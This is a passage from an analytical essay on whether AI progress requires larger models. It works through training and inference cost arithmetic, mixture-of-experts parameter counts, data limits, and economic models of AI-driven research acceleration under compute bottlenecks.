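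Some skills depend on so much background knowledge that it is hard to tell which fact is missing. An experienced doctor may know what to look up only after noticing that the symptoms don't fit the obvious diagnosis. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its model still trails the largest ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge of a field. When Singh and colleagues improved their search queries by aligning them with the correct answers, scores rose on tests of knowledge but hardly changed on other tasks. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) likewise found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger systems when answers could be based on cited papers, but model size still mattered for complex reasoning.

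### Whether a model with a growing store is still a fixed model

Suppose a developer freezes a model's parameters for ten years and adds new documents to its library every day. The model can then answer questions about events that happened after its training stopped. This counts as improvement at a fixed size only if the library isn't part of the model.

If an external library where the model looks up facts doesn't count as part of the model, then the model has gained knowledge without growing, and the claim that further gains need more parameters is false for those facts. If the library does count, then the model has grown, and the storage argument holds, since more knowledge needs more room. But the argument then gives little support to the conclusion that progress depends on the supply of compute, because a larger library needs hardly any more computation per answer.

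Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), which Singh and colleagues cite, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if the owner always has it at hand and trusts it. By that standard, RETRO's database is more plausibly part of the model than a search engine the model uses occasionally, because the network consults the database after every chunk.

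Published parameter counts can depend on whether Engram's tables are included. DeepSeek writes that V4.1-Flash performs comparably to its 1.6-trillion-parameter predecessor with only a third of the total parameters, but that fraction leaves out the tables. Including them raises it to nearly half.

An external store can hold methods as well as facts, including programs, worked examples and computer-checked proofs. Storing methods outside the parameters removes the simplest argument against unlimited improvement, that a fixed number of parameters has only finitely many settings. A universal computer has a small, fixed set of rules but can run any program given enough memory. In principle, a fixed model could do the same if it could reliably read and write an unlimited store.

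Current models are far from reliable enough for that, since they make errors even with the right passage in front of them. Everything they look up also has to pass through a limited context, which for V4.1-Flash is one million tokens. A frozen model could add each theorem it proves to a library and build on it in the next proof, and it might prove a great deal this way. But if a proof depended on an idea that the model could neither come up with nor recognise in what it read, a larger library wouldn't help.

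## What it costs to train and run larger models

A larger model usually costs more to train and can cost more each time someone uses it. The difference depends mainly on how much text the developer trains it on and how many of its parameters are active for each token.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. As the model predicts each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

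The formula doesn't determine how to divide compute between model size and data. Until 2022, developers trained most large language models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then found that size and data should grow in about equal proportion. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) recounts how they tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large and used about as much compute. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much compute.

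To estimate the cost in dollars, we assume that training runs on chips like Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used a price of $3 per hour for the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed. The last column of the table gives the time on Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. *Trends in AI*, a set of industry statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Colossus 2's capacity at 1.5 million H100s.

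| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost at $3 per chip-hour | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | $2.5 million | 33 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | $250 million | 2.3 days |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | $25 billion | 231 days |

Training the trillion-parameter model takes 83 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 35,000 chips. Each chip would draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, for a total of 49 megawatts, about as much as 49,000 American homes use.

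Erdil's price dates from December 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices had fallen to match, the same run would now cost about $110 million, though strong demand can keep those prices higher. Both cost figures cover only a single successful run, not experiments, failed attempts or post-training.

### Adding parameters without adding text

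If a developer keeps the training data fixed, compute grows only in proportion to size. A trillion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the table. The saving comes at the price of a worse model, and the scaling law that Hoffmann's group fitted gives an idea of how much worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) writes it as

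L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, and E is the part no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term depends only on model size and the third only on the amount of training data.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are about 1/3. When the exponents are equal, the loss for a given amount of compute is lowest when the size and data terms are also equal. The table shows how much of the avoidable loss (L − E) remains after an increase in compute, starting from a model with that balance.

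| Increase in compute | All spent on size (%) | Split between size and data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 73 | 68 |
| 100 times | 61 | 46 |
| 1,000 times | 55 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 0 |

Using the first tenfold increase in compute entirely for a larger model lowers loss nearly as much as the best split between model size and data. After that, the lack of new data matters more and more. Even with the best split, halving the avoidable loss takes 64 times as much compute.

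By the same arithmetic, a model of fixed size trained on more and more text would keep half of its avoidable loss, because the size term never changes. This supports the view that gains eventually need more parameters, but only for one design trained to predict text. A better design or cleaner data can lower A, the constant in the size term. The loss also averages over everything in the text, including names and dates that have little to do with skills such as proving a theorem, and the formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

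Researchers still disagree about the best ratio of training data to model size. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to a newer set of training runs and extended them to 2 × 10^25 operations, about the compute used to train GPT-4. At that scale, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, which implies a model with about 94 billion parameters. The paper's own formula gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, which implies 290 to 410 billion parameters. Both estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate ten times beyond the data.

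### Total and active parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the compute formula counts only the active parameters. The largest open-weight model so far is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026), so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active (NVIDIA, 2026). The other 96% let the model store more facts without adding arithmetic for each token.

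This makes a big difference to how much compute training takes. The table applies C = 6ND to five open-weight models, using active parameters for N. The figures for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 come from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of training data sizes, and the others come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Operations |
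|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Llama 3.1, which uses all its parameters for every token, took about four times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it has only a quarter as many parameters. If V4-Pro also used all its parameters for every token, training it on the same text would have taken 33 times as much compute.

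*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides a cleaner comparison. Two of the models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters, and the other has 36 billion but uses fewer than 5 billion at a time. The second took about a seventh of the compute to train, and it matched the first or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. The designs differ in other ways too, so not all of the saving comes from using fewer parameters at a time.

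The university's largest model has 375 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as its 7B model. By the formula, it took only 2.3 times as much pretraining compute, because it has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on less text. One premise of the argument that gains need larger models is that more parameters require more compute, but this is only loosely true for mixture-of-experts models.

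Adding idle experts makes a model harder to train, though. A model with hundreds of experts may send too many tokens to some and hardly any to others, so the rarely used experts learn little. Moonshot AI had to develop a new balancing method for Kimi K3. Models with more experts also need more training text. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, close to the 2022 rule, but about 670 per active parameter.

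### The cost of running a model

A model needs about 2 operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. Kimi K3 therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would need 27 times as many.

The computer still has to hold all the parameters in fast memory, because a different set of experts may be active for the next token. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require ten chips. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights at 4 bits, which reduces them to about 1,400 gigabytes, so they require 18 such chips. Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64.

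Moving a model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so each transfer serves all of them. A large model can be cheap per token if enough people use it at once, but very expensive for a single user.

Long conversations require more arithmetic and memory, because the model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token. Better designs have reduced both a lot. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens, even though it has more active parameters.

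Partly because of such improvements, larger models have not always been more expensive to use. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. Erdil puts the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and its late-2024 price at $60 per million. The prices include different profit margins, so they only roughly indicate what the models cost to run.

Running a model eventually takes more compute than training it did. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and running it takes 2N per token, so the two are equal once the model has processed 3D tokens, whatever its size. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reaches this point after 99 trillion. Spending on running the model probably overtakes spending on training it sooner, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training.

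### Training a smaller model for longer

Since running costs are so important, developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the 20-token rule recommends. The scaling law with exponents of 1/3 shows what this costs. Suppose a developer wants to keep the same loss as a balanced model:

- A model half the size needs about 2.5 times as much text and 23% more training compute.
- A model a quarter of the size needs about 14 times as much text and 3.6 times the compute.
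- A model an eighth of the size can't reach the same loss with any amount of text.

Halving a model's size is worthwhile because it also halves the operations per token. This saving offsets the extra training once the smaller model has processed about 1.4 times as many tokens in use as the larger one would have seen in training. At an eighth of the size, the loss caused by limited size alone is as large as the original model's entire avoidable loss. A developer could then match the larger model only with a better design, better data or some other kind of training.

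In practice, developers train some small models on well over a thousand tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. The ratio was about 3,100 for the K2-Horizon 7B model and 60,000 for Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B.

Distillation is one way past the limit in the formula. A large trained model produces text or detailed predictions, and a smaller model learns from them. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. The small model is cheap to run, but the developer must first pay to train the large one. That cost comes once instead of with every answer, and the developer can spread it over many small models.

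### Letting a smaller model think for longer

A small model can also make up for its size by writing out more reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, while V4-Pro has 49 billion active, so Flash can write nearly four times as many tokens with the same amount of computation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash gets results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. Flash does worse on tests of knowledge and on the most complex tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

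This affects which model a company should train. Longer reasoning makes a model much more expensive to use without adding to the cost of training, so it suits a model that has to answer a few hard questions. For a model that has to answer billions of easy ones, the company should spend more on training and keep the answers short. Erdil also expects larger models to benefit more from long reasoning, because small ones may lose track of their reasoning or miss patterns they need. If he is right, the best model size will grow as computation gets cheaper.

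Newer small models have narrowed the gap in other ways. Before post-training, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* performs about as well as the V4-Pro base model, though it uses at most 16 billion active parameters, a third as many. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training text.

### How large frontier models are

By Erdil's figures, OpenAI's largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023. In December 2024, he estimated that newer models were smaller, with about 200 billion parameters in GPT-4o and about 400 billion in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers don't publish these numbers, so he inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million tokens, which would have been very hard with a model as large as GPT-4.

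Erdil gave several reasons for the fall in model sizes. ChatGPT's success made running costs far more important than developers had expected. Overtraining and distillation improved small models, and long reasoning made fast generation more valuable. Developers were also adjusting to the Chinchilla result, which favored much smaller models trained on more data than earlier scaling laws had recommended. Because this adjustment could happen only once, Erdil expected sizes to rise again, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

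Open-weight models did get larger. Of the 2024 releases that the *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists up to July, the largest is Snowflake Arctic, with 480 billion parameters. Kimi K2 reached a trillion in July 2025, and Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion a year later. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI chose to build a larger model because most open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters while their developers concentrated on post-training and longer reasoning. The company expected diminishing returns from refining models of similar size.

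For closed models, there are a few public statements and some rough estimates. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports Musk's statement that Grok 5, which was then in training, had 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4. Li used recall of obscure facts to estimate the sizes of other closed models. The estimates in the revised version include these:

| Model | Estimate (trillions of parameters) | 90% range |
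|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 0.9–9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.7–6.9 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.6–6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.07–0.75 |

Musk's figure for Grok 4 is within Li's range, but this is weak support for the estimate because the range is tenfold. Above a trillion parameters, the estimates depend on only two open models of known size. Refusals also lower the estimates, and Li uses this to explain why the one for Claude Opus 4.8 is only about a quarter of the one for Opus 4.5.

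Even the ranges don't capture all the uncertainty. The first version of Li's study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Corrections by Sturb and LawrenceC lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't believe that number either. The estimates can't show whether models have returned to GPT-4's size or grown well beyond it.

Over a longer period, the rise and fall can look like a plateau. *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (BizTechReports, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Omdia in which the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before.

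Larger models still tend to score higher. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial qualifications, compared nine open-weight models without search or other tools and found a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameters. But two of the results show that a model can score higher without being larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 after further post-training of the same 2.8-trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat three models roughly twice its size, each with about a trillion parameters.

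### Growth in compute and spending

Training compute has grown much more steadily than model size. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. The largest run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly four times the trillion-parameter example above. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year and computing power per dollar 1.49 times, which together give about 5.2 times the compute, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

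Under the 2022 rule, model size grows with the square root of compute. If developers had followed it, frontier models would have become about 15 times as large between March 2023 and July 2026, reaching about 26 trillion parameters if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion. Kimi K3 has about a tenth of that, and Musk's figure for Grok 5 is less than a quarter of it. Much of the extra compute evidently went into longer training, reinforcement learning and the production of training data.

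Capability gains didn't slow down as a result. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. This is good evidence that rapid progress doesn't need equally rapid growth in parameters. It is much weaker evidence that progress doesn't need rapid growth in compute, because compute kept growing throughout.

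Some of the growth in compute came from training runs getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the longest to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. The leading companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue once they have most of it.

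### Getting more from the same compute

Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance differ enormously. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, which is close to the factor of about three a year that Genewein and colleagues used.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for a much lower rate. It separates improvements in the core learning method from other changes, such as methods for handling longer contexts, and finds that the core's efficiency has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At the other extreme, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one. A commenter replies that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually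 large amounts of compute for their ability and so are easy to match with much less.

Over three years, these rates would multiply efficiency by about 2, 27 and 216,000. The highest seems far too high for progress at the frontier, where nobody has an inefficient predecessor to catch up with. The other two rates still lead to very different growth in effective compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 6.5-fold if efficiency improves by 30% a year and 15-fold if it triples.

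The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad academic test, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The price of that performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to 7 cents. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distilling ever-better large models into small ones. If so, the price of a given ability may fall more slowly when the largest models stop improving.

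### How much text is left

Developers may run out of training data before they run out of money. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of its analysis, Epoch AI estimates the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, equal to about a ninth of that stock.

Under the 20-token rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 200 trillion tokens of text, two-thirds of the entire stock. An ordinary model of that size would cost $25 billion to train by the earlier calculation. If it activated the same share of its parameters as Kimi K3, training would take about 4.5 × 10^26 operations and cost roughly $900 million. That is slightly less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so a large developer could already afford it but would have much more trouble finding 200 trillion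 tokens of good text.

Developers can repeat text, paraphrase it or have models write more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* adds this to the scaling law by replacing D with

D + ηD′

where D′ is the number of repeated or generated tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is what each is worth compared with a fresh one. If η were 0.5, adding 300 trillion such tokens to 300 trillion fresh ones would be like having 450 trillion. With an exponent of 1/3, the data term would shrink by 13%. The value of η isn't fixed, and it depends on the method, the size of the model and how much derived text the developer has already added.

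Generated text is already a large part of some training sets. The K2-Horizon researchers produced about 10 trillion tokens of it, and Arcee's Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were generated. Generated text can't supply facts that both the generating model and its sources lack.

Generating training text also takes compute. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^24 operations to produce 10 trillion tokens, nearly half of what it took to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. A smaller generator would need less, and the same text can be used to train several models. But checking the output, or generating several versions and keeping the best, would take more compute. So a shortage of fresh text doesn't have to stop progress, but producing more training data would take compute that text from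 the web did not require.

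## Forecasts of AI progress when compute is limited

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but the total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slows to that rate, the effect on AI progress depends on why models have been improving. If models can improve one another without getting larger, progress could continue at its present rate, or accelerate, with no new chips. If gains need larger models, better methods can get more out of a fixed supply of chips for a while, but progress will eventually slow.

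If methods become three times as efficient each year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute grew only 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to improve sixfold a year to match that. If the number of chips stopped growing, efficiency would have to improve 15-fold. Human researchers are unlikely to speed up their work that much, so forecasts of rapid progress on limited chips assume that AI systems will do much of the research.

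A developer with a fixed number of chips can still build a larger model by training for longer, activating fewer parameters per token or wasting less chip time. Rapid progress without new chips would therefore not prove that a model of fixed size can improve indefinitely.

### Researchers and chips as inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model AI research as production with two inputs. Researchers, human or AI, supply cognitive labour, and chips supply the compute for experiments. The rate at which methods improve is

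dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

where A is the efficiency of current methods, K is research compute, L is labour and θ sets the scale. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain gets harder to find as methods improve. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work when many researchers work at once. F combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort.

The shape of F depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

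With an elasticity of 2, compute and labour are close substitutes. If they also have equal weight, F = (½√K + ½√L)². Starting from one unit of each, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort about 30-fold with compute unchanged. In practice, researchers could make up for the lack of extra experiments by choosing and designing experiments better. With an elasticity of zero, the two are strict complements and F is whichever of K and L is smaller. From the same starting point, extra researchers then add nothing, because they have no chips to test their ideas on.

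The table shows research effort, relative to its starting level, when labour grows and compute does not.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 266 | 25,000 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI can fully replace a human researcher. Better methods let the same chips run more copies of it, so A raises L, which in turn raises A. Whether this loop accelerates depends on σ. In an example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, progress eventually grows as A^(φ+λ) = A^1.2 if σ is above 1, so a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by 58%. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, the exponent is 0.85 and the same gain lowers the growth rate by 29%.

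If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can accelerate without limit only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company for one year. They used staff numbers from a business database, wages from accounts and job sites, rental prices for chips, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

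Their basic version gave an elasticity of 2.58, well into the range of substitutes. But it assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful for research however large the leading models are. Their alternative version counts near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with that of the largest training runs, and it gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

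The two answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If operations become ten times cheaper and the largest training run becomes a thousand times bigger, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs a hundred times as much. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant price is that of an operation, they were replacing labour with an input that was getting cheaper, so compute and labour look like substitutes. They look like complements if the laboratories needed frontier experiments, because then they were spending a larger share on something that was getting more expensive.

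The frontier version is the most relevant to whether gains need larger models. If they do, researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of those models, and each test takes more compute as the models grow. Better methods don't remove this constraint, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the largest run by the same factor. A million AI researchers on today's chips would then speed up progress very little. Whitfill and Wu measure size by training compute, though, so their estimate doesn't show that experiments need more parameters.

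There is also a statistical reason to prefer the frontier version. Adding training compute to the regression changed the elasticity completely, which shouldn't have happened if the basic version were correct.

However, the data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier regression, which helps explain its almost perfect fit (an R² of 0.98).

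*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Whether experiments have to be large

Tom Davidson had responded to the compute objection four months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had noted that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could make it only about six times as fast.

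Davidson objects that such estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a forecast has to extend them across several orders of magnitude. Under the formula behind the table, doubling the labour raises output by 38% if the elasticity is 0.71 and by 46% if it is 2. Noise in the data could easily hide that difference, even though output has a low ceiling at an elasticity of 0.71 and no ceiling at 2.

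The manufacturing figures also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas automated AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. There may also be ways to improve AI that need few large experiments, and only one of them has to work.

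Davidson also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments, and that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. He answers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by saying that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller ones. The historical record also seems to support him. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, methods should have improved more slowly, but Davidson sees no sign that they did.

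This is a good argument against strict complements, but the growth in model size may have hidden the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach's group that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements apparently help only in large models. If so, part of the measured progress in methods happened because compute was growing, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

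Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration but could well stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. The elasticity range rests partly on his untested judgement that a ceiling of less than ten times today's speed is implausible, which he reached by asking researchers what they could do with abundant labour.

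### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask, without needing to know σ, whether today's models speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that methods become three times as efficient each year and that this has required research effort to triple each year too. On Epoch AI's benchmark index, a threefold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For progress to sustain itself, a model that scores seven points higher would therefore have to triple research effort on its own, an increase of about 15% per point.

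They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. At 9% per point, a seven-point rise doesn't quite double research effort, so progress would slow unless more people or chips made up the difference.

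The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity and because their work is only part of what research needs. But the effect seems to be growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 15% threshold also depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year for all methods together. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and current models are already above it. At the 30% a year that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* defends, the threshold rises to about 60%. The calibration therefore can't show whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

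METR, which evaluates AI models and employs the lead author, is similarly cautious in a note on the work. It calls the calibration "very loose" and says the evidence for any particular bottleneck is too weak to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain quantity is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better methods. IFP, an American policy institute, reached a similar view in August, finding evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but much less understanding of how much this would speed up AI progress.

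AI progress could also accelerate only briefly. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief accelerations like this, and think gains are more likely in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than across the whole economy.

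Their model also includes a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue pays for more chips. Progress could accelerate this way even if it always needed larger models, but only as fast as companies could build chip factories, power stations and data centres. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, described such limits in a January 2026 interview reported in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026). He said that memory chips were the current shortage and that "it'll probably be something else tomorrow".

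### How long each round takes

Models of this kind usually treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system takes time to design, train and test. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the "generation time" and shows that the most extreme forecasts depend on it.

In the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^r, capability (A) reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Nobody expects this literally, but it represents growth that accelerates until something outside the model stops it. Ord shows that capability can't reach infinity at a finite date if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, however large the gains. For example, if capability squared every six months, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000, it would grow much faster than exponentially but still be finite on every date.

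For capability to reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds of improvement have to keep getting shorter. If the first takes 26 weeks and each one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a year. But if no round can take less than a week, every round from the sixth on takes a week. If capability doubles each round, it then doubles weekly, which is extremely fast but still exponential, so capability remains finite at any date.

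The length of a round depends heavily on whether each new model has to be larger. By the earlier arithmetic, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train. If the number of chips is fixed and the models keep growing, each round would take longer than the last unless better methods made up the difference. Rounds that only retrain an existing model can be very short, like the four-hour transfer by Feng and colleagues. But they need something to check their results, and unchecked self-training has tended to stall or collapse.

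### Friction in the laboratory

Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about language models, accepts that models now help build their successors but expects the gains to diminish. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

One of his reasons is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to make many changes work together in one model. Anthropic's automated research on weak supervision fits this pattern. The copies of Claude did very well on a score they could check at any time, but one of their methods made no clear difference to a production model.

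Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel, because similar models tend to have similar ideas and people still have to direct them. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If 20% of a project has to happen in sequence, ten agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast. That limit rises if better models can take over the sequential work and do it faster than people.

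The remaining friction Lambert describes is that executives decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to unsupervised agents. This would slow a company down only while its managers thought they made better choices than the agents.

### What Google DeepMind has reported

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

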